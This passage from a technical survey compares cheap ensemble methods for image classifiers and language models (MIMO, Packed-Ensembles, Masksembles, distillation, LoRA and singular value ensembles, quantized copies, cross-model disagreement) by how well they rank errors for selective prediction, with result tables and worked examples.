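On ImageNet, the sub-ensemble's AURC was 0.098, about a third higher than the single network's 0.073. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly equal. The heads' disagreement was no better than chance at recognizing images from outside CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.50), as one would expect if the heads were almost identical.

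Identical heads would explain the lack of improvement but not the worse result on ImageNet, since ten copies of a good head should perform as well as one. The body is a more likely cause of the worse result, because Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of the single network but trained only the heads of the sub-ensemble. The ImageNet comparison may therefore reflect the difference between the two bodies as well as the effect of adding heads.

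### Several images at once

The multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network of Havasi and colleagues avoids shared features by giving each head its own image to classify during training. With three heads, the first layer reads three images stacked together, so it has nine colour channels instead of three. The images are drawn independently at random from the training set, so features of one don't help to classify another, and training tends to divide the network into separate subnetworks. To make a prediction, the system feeds in three copies of the same image and averages the three outputs.

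Only the first and last layers grow, which adds 0.03% to storage and 0.01% to arithmetic for a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million weights. Havasi and colleagues checked whether the subnetworks separate by changing one input at a time and recording which hidden units responded. Almost every unit responded to only one of the inputs. The subnetworks' predictions differed from each other about as much as those of separately trained networks.

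The table shows their results for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The thin networks have half the usual number of filters, so four of them need about as much arithmetic as one full network.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8% | 0.086 | 0.632 |
| Three heads on one body | 79.5% | 0.048 | 0.636 |
| TreeNet, three branches | 80.8% | 0.047 | 0.961 |
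| MIMO, three members | 82.0% | 0.022 | 0.639 |
| Four thin networks | 81.5% | 0.017 | 0.823 |
| Four full networks | 82.7% | 0.021 | 2.536 |

MIMO achieved about three quarters of the full ensemble's accuracy gain in a quarter of the time. The thin networks came close to MIMO without special design, although they took somewhat longer. The heads on one shared body had a much lower calibration error than the single network but were no more accurate. Havasi and colleagues did not report AURC for any of these systems.

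The savings apply only to prediction. MIMO trained on each batch several times, so training took about as much compute as training an ordinary ensemble. It also requires a network large enough to hold several complete classifiers. Accuracy and likelihood were best with two to four members and declined with more, because each subnetwork had less capacity.

A ResNet-50 was too small to hold even two independent subnetworks for ImageNet. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave both heads the same image with probability $\rho$ during training, which lets them share features. At $\rho=0$ the subnetworks are independent but weak, and near $\rho=1$ they become so similar that averaging their predictions hardly helps. With $\rho=0.6$, accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for one network. A TreeNet with two branches reached 78.1% but took about a third longer per image.

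Limited capacity may also explain why MIMO did slightly worse than a single network in Thuy and Benoit's test on industrial parts, since their network had only about 81,000 weights.

### Narrow networks side by side

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) uses grouped convolutions to keep the ensemble members separate. These divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each group only to the matching group in the next layer. Each group is then a narrow network with its own weights, and a graphics processor can run all the groups in one pass.

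Dividing an ordinary network among $M$ members would make each one very narrow, so the method first widens the whole network by a factor $\alpha$. Each member then has $\alpha/M$ of the original width. Because the weights in a layer grow with the product of its input and output widths, the total relative to one ordinary network is

$$M\left(\frac{\alpha}{M}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{M}$$

apart from small differences in the first and last layers. With four members and $\alpha=2$, each member has half the original width, and together they have as many weights as one ordinary network. For example, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs becomes four blocks of 256 by 256. With $\alpha=M$, the method becomes an ordinary deep ensemble. A further setting splits each member's channels into $\gamma$ groups, which divides the number of weights by $\gamma$ again.

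The table shows accuracy with four members. The CIFAR versions used $\alpha=\gamma=2$ and had fewer weights than a single network.

| Dataset and network | One network | Packed-Ensemble | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
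| ImageNet, larger ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |

Packed-Ensembles did best where the network was large for its task. On CIFAR-100, the packed ResNet-50 matched the full ensemble with 16% of its weights, but the packed ResNet-18 achieved less than half the full ensemble's gain. On ImageNet, the packed ResNet-50 barely improved on a single network, even with $\alpha=3$.

Xia and Bouganis tested the same ImageNet networks on selective prediction, using weights published by Laurent and colleagues. At 5% selective risk, the Packed-Ensemble reached 53.7% coverage, compared with 54.2% for one ResNet-50, although it used 9.29 billion MACs per image, more than twice as many as the ResNet-50. Two separate networks together reached 57.5% with fewer MACs than the Packed-Ensemble. At 80% coverage, the Packed-Ensemble's risk was 12.7%, slightly lower than the single network's but a full percentage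 point higher than the pair's.

The Packed-Ensemble did not make up for this with speed. On a GPU, it processed 335 images per second, compared with 439 for two separate networks run in sequence. It was faster than the two networks only when processing one image at a time on a CPU, taking 67.6 milliseconds compared with 84.2.

Xia and Bouganis suggest that a ResNet-50 has less spare capacity on ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR datasets. Each packed member had three quarters of the normal width, and so a little over half the normal arithmetic, but still had to distinguish a thousand classes. Packing improved accuracy more with the larger ResNet-50 (see the table), which fits this explanation, as does MIMO's capacity problem with ImageNet. However, nobody has reported a selective prediction test of the larger packed network to show whether extra capacity improves the ranking as well as the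 accuracy.

The packed ResNet-50 was much better at recognizing unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.882 on photographs of textures, compared with 0.809 for a single network and 0.834 for an ensemble of four separate ones. Laurent and colleagues scored the ensembles by mutual information and the single network by its confidence, so part of the packed network's lead over the single network may come from this difference in scoring.

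### Fixed masks

Masksembles create ensemble members by switching off different parts of one network. Monte Carlo dropout also does this, but it draws a new random selection of units for every pass. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) argues that this forces every unit to work with every other, which makes the predictions too similar. Masksembles instead use a small set of masks, fixed in advance, that determine which units are switched off. During training, each example uses one mask at random. To make a prediction, Masksembles run the network once with each mask and average the results.

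A scale $S$ sets how much the masks overlap. Each mask keeps a random fraction $1/S$ of a layer's units, so two masks have about $1/S^2$ of the units in common. Dividing this by the share of units that at least one of them keeps gives the overlap:

$$\frac{1/S^2}{2/S-1/S^2}=\frac{1}{2S-1}$$

The masks are identical at $S=1$, where their overlap is 1. The overlap falls to one third at $S=2$ and one fifth at $S=3$. Very large values of $S$ give almost separate networks, as in a deep ensemble, while a very large number of masks reduces the method to dropout. If the layer keeps its original size, raising $S$ also leaves each member with fewer units, so the members become more varied but individually weaker.

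Masksembles save storage but not computation at prediction time. In tests by Laurent and colleagues, a Masksemble of four ResNet-18 networks had 11.24 million weights, compared with 11.17 million for one network, but needed as much arithmetic as four separate networks. Durasov and colleagues report performance similar to deep ensembles, but the results of Laurent and colleagues only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the Masksemble was as accurate as a single ResNet-18 and much better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.009 compared with 0.035. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, its accuracy was 73.6%, more than four percentage points below that of one network. These results cover only accuracy and calibration, so how well Masksembles rank errors remains an open question.

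In the same tests, MIMO performed about as well as a single network, but the tests may not have evaluated the method properly. Laurent and colleagues list $\rho=1$ for MIMO. If they define $\rho$ as Havasi and colleagues do, the heads always received the same image during training, so training did not encourage them to form separate subnetworks.

### Training one network to imitate an ensemble

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a trained model, the teacher. When the teacher is an ensemble, training the student adds to the total training time, but only the student has to run at prediction time.

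The usual method copies the average. If $q$ is the student's prediction and $D$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, training minimizes

$$D\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\,\Big\|\,q\right)$$

over the training inputs. A perfect student would have the ensemble's averaged confidence and entropy for every input, and therefore the same risk-coverage curve. It would not show how far the members disagreed. In the worked example with four members, input A had unanimous probabilities of 0.60 and input B had probabilities ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. The student learns to output 0.60 for both. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) describes this trade-off in general terms: ordinary distillation keeps the quality of the predictions and the total uncertainty but loses the ensemble's diversity.

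This loss usually matters little for rejection, because in the tests described earlier pure disagreement mostly ranked errors less well than scores based on the average, and added little to them. The same holds for regression. If a student with one normal distribution copies an ensemble's mixture of normal distributions, its best fit has the mixture's mean and total variance. The student therefore keeps $\sigma_*^2$, the rejection score recommended earlier for regression, but loses the split between noise and disagreement.

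*Hydra* (2020) copies the members one by one. The student has a shared body and one head for each member of the ensemble, and training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}D(p_m\,\|\,q_m)$$

where $q_m$ is the output of head $m$. Any score that a user could compute from the original members is then available from the heads, including mutual information and the share of dissenting votes. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes Hydra's heads as linear, like those of the sub-ensemble in probly. But sub-ensemble heads all learn from the same labels, whereas each Hydra head has its own target. Training also pushes the body to compute features that distinguish the members, so the heads have something to disagree about.

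*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) trains a student to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions without separate heads. The student outputs a positive number $\beta_k$ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Training maximizes the likelihood of the members' predictions under this distribution. The average prediction for class $k$ is $\beta_k/\beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is the sum of all the $\beta_k$, and a larger $\beta_0$ means closer agreement among the members.

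For input A, the student might output 600 and 400. For input B, values of about 0.24 and 0.16 match the mean and variance of the members' predictions. Both pairs give an average of 0.60, so the ranking by averaged confidence does not change, but $\beta_0$ adds a separate measure of disagreement. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the method to regression.

A Dirichlet distribution describes spread with a single number, so it can't represent every pattern of disagreement between members. For example, if two members predict (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.85, 0.10), they disagree about the first two classes but agree exactly about the third. Any Dirichlet distribution that allows for this disagreement also implies uncertainty about the third class's probability. Hydra can represent this case, but its student grows with the number of members.

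Both approaches depend on the inputs used for distillation. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the ensemble members nearly agree on it. The student then gets few examples of the disagreement that lowers the ensemble's average confidence on hard new inputs. If the ensemble gives a wrong answer an average confidence of 0.79 but the student gives it 0.99, the error returns to the top of the confidence ranking. Adding unlabelled inputs can help, since the ensemble provides the targets.

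Galil and colleagues found better error ranking in distilled networks, which is indirect evidence that imitating a teacher can help. Their result does not show how much an ensemble adds as a teacher. Measuring that would require distilling the same student once from a single network and once from an ensemble.

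## Ensembles of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, a system can use the probabilities of the option letters to treat the model as a classifier, so the scores described earlier still apply. Obtaining several members is difficult. Members made from one model with little extra computation have so far improved calibration more clearly than error ranking. Comparing the answers of separately developed models looks more promising for rejection, but such models also share many errors.

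### Why the original recipe breaks down

Starting every ensemble member from its own random weights would require repeating pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. Few organizations can afford to do that several times. Most users instead fine-tune a published model on a smaller dataset.

*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) describes two problems with building an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of one large language model. The first is that the copies take up a lot of memory and are slow to load. LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion parameters, takes up 25 GB and needs about 6 seconds to load onto a graphics processor. Five fine-tuned copies take up 125 GB, and a processor with room for only one would spend about half a minute loading them in turn. Earlier researchers who fine-tuned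 every weight had used much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The second problem is that all the copies start from the same pretrained weights, which removes an important source of variety.

Asking one model the same question several times is much easier than building an ensemble. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so repeated answers can differ, and a system can reject questions when the answers disagree. This resembles an ensemble vote, but every answer comes from the same weights. More samples only estimate that one model's probabilities more precisely, and for a multiple-choice question a single pass already gives those probabilities. If the model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all agree on it about 74% of the time. A second model that gives the same option 0.31 would lower the average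 confidence to 0.64.

### Small adapters on one shared model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the correction is $\alpha BA$, where $B$ is $d$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $k$, $\alpha$ is a constant and the rank $r$ is small. An ensemble of such corrections, called adapters, works as follows:

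1. Load the pretrained model and freeze its weights.
2. For each member, fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The correction is then zero, so every member starts with the pretrained model's predictions.
3. Train only that member's $A$ and $B$ on the fine-tuning data, shuffled in its own order.
4. Save the adapters and discard nothing else, since the members share the original model.
5. For a new question, run the shared model once with each adapter and average the probabilities of the answer options.

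A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Wang and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in LLaMA-13b. Each ensemble member's adapters took up 30 MB, so five members add 0.15 GB to the model's 25 GB. Loading one member's adapters took a tenth of a second. Adapters don't reduce the computation per prediction, because each member still needs its own pass through all 13 billion weights.

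Random initialization and data order can each make the adapters differ. Wang and colleagues varied each while fixing the other and found that data order contributed more to the ensemble's performance. Fort and colleagues found the opposite for networks trained from scratch, probably because the adapters all begin with identical predictions, whatever random numbers $A$ contains.

### What the early tests measured

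Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of five adapters on six multiple-choice datasets. Averaging usually improved accuracy and calibration but did not eliminate overconfidence. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the ensemble without extra regularization was 41% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.40, which implies an average confidence of about 81% if it was overconfident throughout. The training set had only 411 questions, which makes overfitting easy. Wang and colleagues did not measure error ranking, and their AUROCs are for recognizing questions from another subject area.

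In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained five adapters for Mistral-7b on everyday-knowledge questions and plotted entropy and mutual information separately for right and wrong answers. On the MMLU science questions, many of the ensemble's wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information, so a system that rejected answers with high mutual information would accept them. They report no AURC, and their AUROCs also compare datasets, so the plots don't show how well either score ranks errors overall.

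In an appendix on language models, Rabanser and Papernot tested ranking directly, using Gemma 3-IT 4B on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not lower E-AURC, whereas an ensemble of five copies fine-tuned with LoRA improved both calibration and E-AURC. Elsewhere in the appendix, they used the single model without further fine-tuning. If they also did so in this comparison, training on the task may explain part of the ensemble's gain.

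A larger single model also lowered E-AURC. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma reached 0.091 on ARC-Challenge and 0.082 on MMLU, compared with 0.114 and 0.107 for the 4-billion version. It was also much more accurate, so better ranking does not explain all of the improvement. But running the 12-billion model once takes less arithmetic than running the 4-billion model five times, so an ensemble of five small copies has to beat the larger model to be worth running.

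### Singular value ensembles

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, store even less per member. They use the fact that any weight matrix can be written as

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Multiplying an input by $V^{\top}$ measures how much of it lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ multiplies each amount by its own number, called a singular value, and $U$ turns the results into an output. All members share the pretrained $U$ and $V$, and each trains its own singular values:

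$$W^{(m)}=U\Sigma^{(m)}V^{\top}$$

If the pretrained matrix multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 1, one member might multiply them by 3.1 and 0.9, and another by 2.8 and 1.2. Each member starts with random changes of about 1% and has its own output layer. Training minimizes the average of the members' separate losses, which avoids the learner collusion described earlier.

Each member needs 4,096 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a sixteenth of what a rank-8 adapter needs. Sixteen members increase the size of LLaMA-2-7B by only about 0.2%. Prediction is still slow. With BERT-base, a much smaller language model, eight members took 21.9 milliseconds per input, compared with 3.1 for one network and 24.8 for eight separate networks run in sequence.

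The table gives accuracy and calibration error, both in percent, for LLaMA-2-7B on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and BERT-base on SST-2 (whether a film review is positive). The SST-2 ensembles have eight members. On ARC-Easy, the deep ensemble has three members, the LoRA ensemble five and the singular value ensemble 16.

| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Easy | Calibration error, ARC-Easy | Accuracy, SST-2 | Calibration error, SST-2 |
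|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 84.7 | 13.4 | 92.5 | 6.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.8 | 9.9 | 93.2 | 4.7 |
| LoRA ensemble | 86.0 | 9.0 | 92.7 | 3.8 |
| Singular value ensemble | 85.8 | 3.8 | 92.0 | 2.8 |

Calibration improved greatly on both tasks, and an ensemble of four models reduced calibration error on ARC-Easy to 5.8%. Accuracy changed little, and on SST-2 it was slightly lower than a single model's. Neither calibration nor accuracy measures whether wrong answers moved down the confidence ranking.

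The paper's only rejection test uses CIFAR-100 images and a single training run. The singular value ensemble and a deep ensemble of four both had an AURC of 0.028 with averaged confidence, and 0.035 and 0.034 respectively with mutual information. The singular value ensemble made slightly fewer errors (14.2% against 14.9%), so its equal AURC suggests that its ranking was no better than the deep ensemble's. Its members also disagreed much less, with an average mutual information of 0.007 nats compared with 0.110. The test didn't include a single network, so it doesn't show whether averaging improved the ranking, or by how much.

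### Differently rounded copies of one model

People who run language models on their own computers often store the weights at reduced precision, which is called quantization. An 8-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 256 levels, a 6-bit copy to one of 64 and a 3-bit copy to one of eight. This rounding changes some of the model's answers. *One Model, Two Precisions*, a November 2026 study from Intel, tests whether disagreement between two such copies reveals errors. The second copy would add a member to the ensemble without extra training.

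The study tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 8,398 questions from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The 8-bit copy of each model answered the questions. The rejection score was one minus the probability that a less precise copy gave to the same answer, and the baseline was the entropy of the 8-bit copy's prediction. The researchers chose the best copy and score on half of the questions and measured performance on the other half. For both models, they chose the 6-bit copy, the most precise of the candidates.

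For the second reading, they also tried having the 8-bit copy answer the question again with its options rotated by one place instead. The table gives AUROC for error detection and AURC.

| Rejection score | AUROC, 0.6B | AURC, 0.6B | AUROC, 1.7B | AURC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0.682 | 0.341 | 0.767 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement of the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.343 | 0.766 | 0.155 |
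| Disagreement after moving the options | 0.732 | 0.312 | 0.809 | 0.135 |

Accuracy is the same in every row for a given model, so the rows differ only in ranking. The second precision was no better than the baseline that needs no extra computation, and for the larger model its AURC was significantly worse. On the smaller model, its score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so it mostly repeated information already in the first copy's probabilities. Combining it with three measures of the 8-bit copy's confidence raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.691 on the smaller model and from 0.765 to 0.770 on the larger one. This is close to the experiment that would have settled DEGRE's claim about disagreement, and the benefit was very small.

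Adding random noise of the same size as 4-bit rounding errors gave an average AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.550 for the rounding itself, so rounding had no special benefit. Rougher copies were worse ensemble members because they often disagreed with correct answers. Voting among four different 4-bit copies gave an AUROC of 0.574, and their mutual information was no better than chance.

Moving the options worked better because it tests whether the answer depends on its position in the list, which small changes to the weights leave unchanged. On one MMLU question about the philosopher John Stuart Mill, the model gave a wrong option a probability of 0.894. The 6-bit copy gave it 0.361, and the 8-bit copy gave it 0.090 after the options moved. On another question, the wrong answer had a probability of 0.972 originally, 0.961 at 6 bits, and 0.294 with the options moved. The gain resembles the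 one Ashukha and colleagues got from running one network on altered copies of an image.

Even this second reading was a poor use of computation when a larger model was available. Using it to choose 20% of questions for the 1.7B model raised the system's accuracy from 49.5% to 56.7%. While reading the same total number of bytes of weights, the system could instead use the entropy score, which needs no extra computation, to send 51% of questions to the larger model and reach 61.3% accuracy. All these results come from very small models, simulated rounding and multiple-choice questions, so larger models and written answers could behave differently.

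### Comparing free-text answers from different models

Free-text answers have no fixed list of classes, and two answers can use different words for the same fact. "Paris" and "It is the French capital" should count as agreement. There are three common ways to judge this:

- An entailment model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, can group answers that imply each other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) groups answers with an entailment model and warns that its mistakes can carry over into the uncertainty score.
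- An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a system can group answers whose lists are similar enough. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.75, adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups, which is known as semantic entropy.
- A system can skip the grouping and average the similarity between pairs of answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that grouping works less well for longer answers, because it ignores how similar the answers within a group are and how far apart the groups are.

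Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use pairwise similarity to compare one model with itself and with others. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be $n$ sampled answers from the model that responds to the user, $r^{(i)}_1,\dots,r^{(i)}_n$ the answers from comparison model $i$, and $s$ a similarity between 0 and 1. The model's disagreement with itself is

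$$U_{\text{self}}=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j}s(r_k,r_j)$$

and its disagreement with $m$ comparison models is

$$U_{\text{total}}=1-\frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k,j}s\big(r_k,r^{(i)}_j\big)$$

They call the difference $U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{self}}$ epistemic uncertainty and recommend rejecting on the total.

Suppose a model is asked several times what year a bridge opened and always answers 1931, but the correct year is 1934. Of four other models, one answers 1931, two answer 1934 and one answers 1929. If $s$ is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, the model's disagreement with itself is 0 and the total is 0.75. On another question, the model always gives the right year and three of the four others agree, so the total is 0.25. Comparison with other models separates these two answers, while repeated sampling can't because the model is consistent on both questions.

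Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models from different companies, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on ten tasks that included factual questions, mathematics, translation and summarization. For each question, they computed self-disagreement from ten answers by one model and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five. Total uncertainty had a better AUROC for error detection and also did better in selective prediction. The comparison models never change the answer, so the gain comes from better ranking of which answers are likely to be wrong. The method requires access to all five models, which together would take up nearly 80 GB at 16 bits per weight. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes affect the results.

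Disagreement between models was most useful when a model rarely disagreed with itself. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones. Disagreement between models also helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. Two good summaries of an article can emphasize different points, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence of a mistake.

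*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) adds a second model as a verifier and finds that a simple weighted average of self-disagreement and cross-model disagreement performs close to an oracle. In practice, according to Hamidieh and colleagues, the method uses the verifier only when self-disagreement is intermediate. Like the window cascade for images, this saves computation but misses errors that the first model repeats consistently. Hamidieh and colleagues found a second model most useful for detecting those errors.

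Two other recent papers use agreement between models differently. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) feeds the same written chain of reasoning to two models and counts the tokens where their predictions diverge strongly, on the hypothesis that unreliable reasoning contains more of them. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) trains a system to predict whether an answer is right from patterns of agreement between models. The paper reports better calibration than the models' own confidence, but this doesn't establish whether the system is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

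### When different models make the same mistake

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they rarely choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of such questions. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, so on 10,000 questions, comparing their answers would reveal only about three of the roughly 2,200 errors they shared.

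More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. Replacing weak comparison models with strong ones may therefore reduce false alarms but leave a larger share of the remaining errors undetected.

On some questions, nearly every model picks the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all got 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On one of these questions, all 37 picked the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of them did. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, only about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one.

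*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, found a similar pattern in newer models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, but a vote can also do worse than the best model because many of the voters are weaker. Agreement might still be a good rejection score even though the vote did poorly. A system could keep the best model's answers and use the other 14 models only to decide which of them to withhold, but the paper doesn't report that test.

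Shared errors weaken a system that accepts one model's answer only when a second model gives the same one. Suppose model A answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong, and model B gets 50 of those wrong, along with 50 that A gets right. If B picks its wrong options at random, about 17 of A's errors get through, and selective risk falls from 10% to 1.9% at 87% coverage. If B instead picks the same wrong option as A 87% of the time when both are wrong, about 44 get through, and the risk falls only by about half, to 4.9% at 89% coverage.

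These rates come from multiple-choice tests, where there are few wrong options and one is often deliberately tempting. A free-text question about a date or a name has many possible wrong answers, so two models that don't know the right one are less likely to give the same wrong answer. This could explain why Hamidieh and colleagues found cross-model disagreement so useful despite the high rates of shared error elsewhere. Disagreement would help less with popular misconceptions, which models from different companies can all learn from the same kinds of text.
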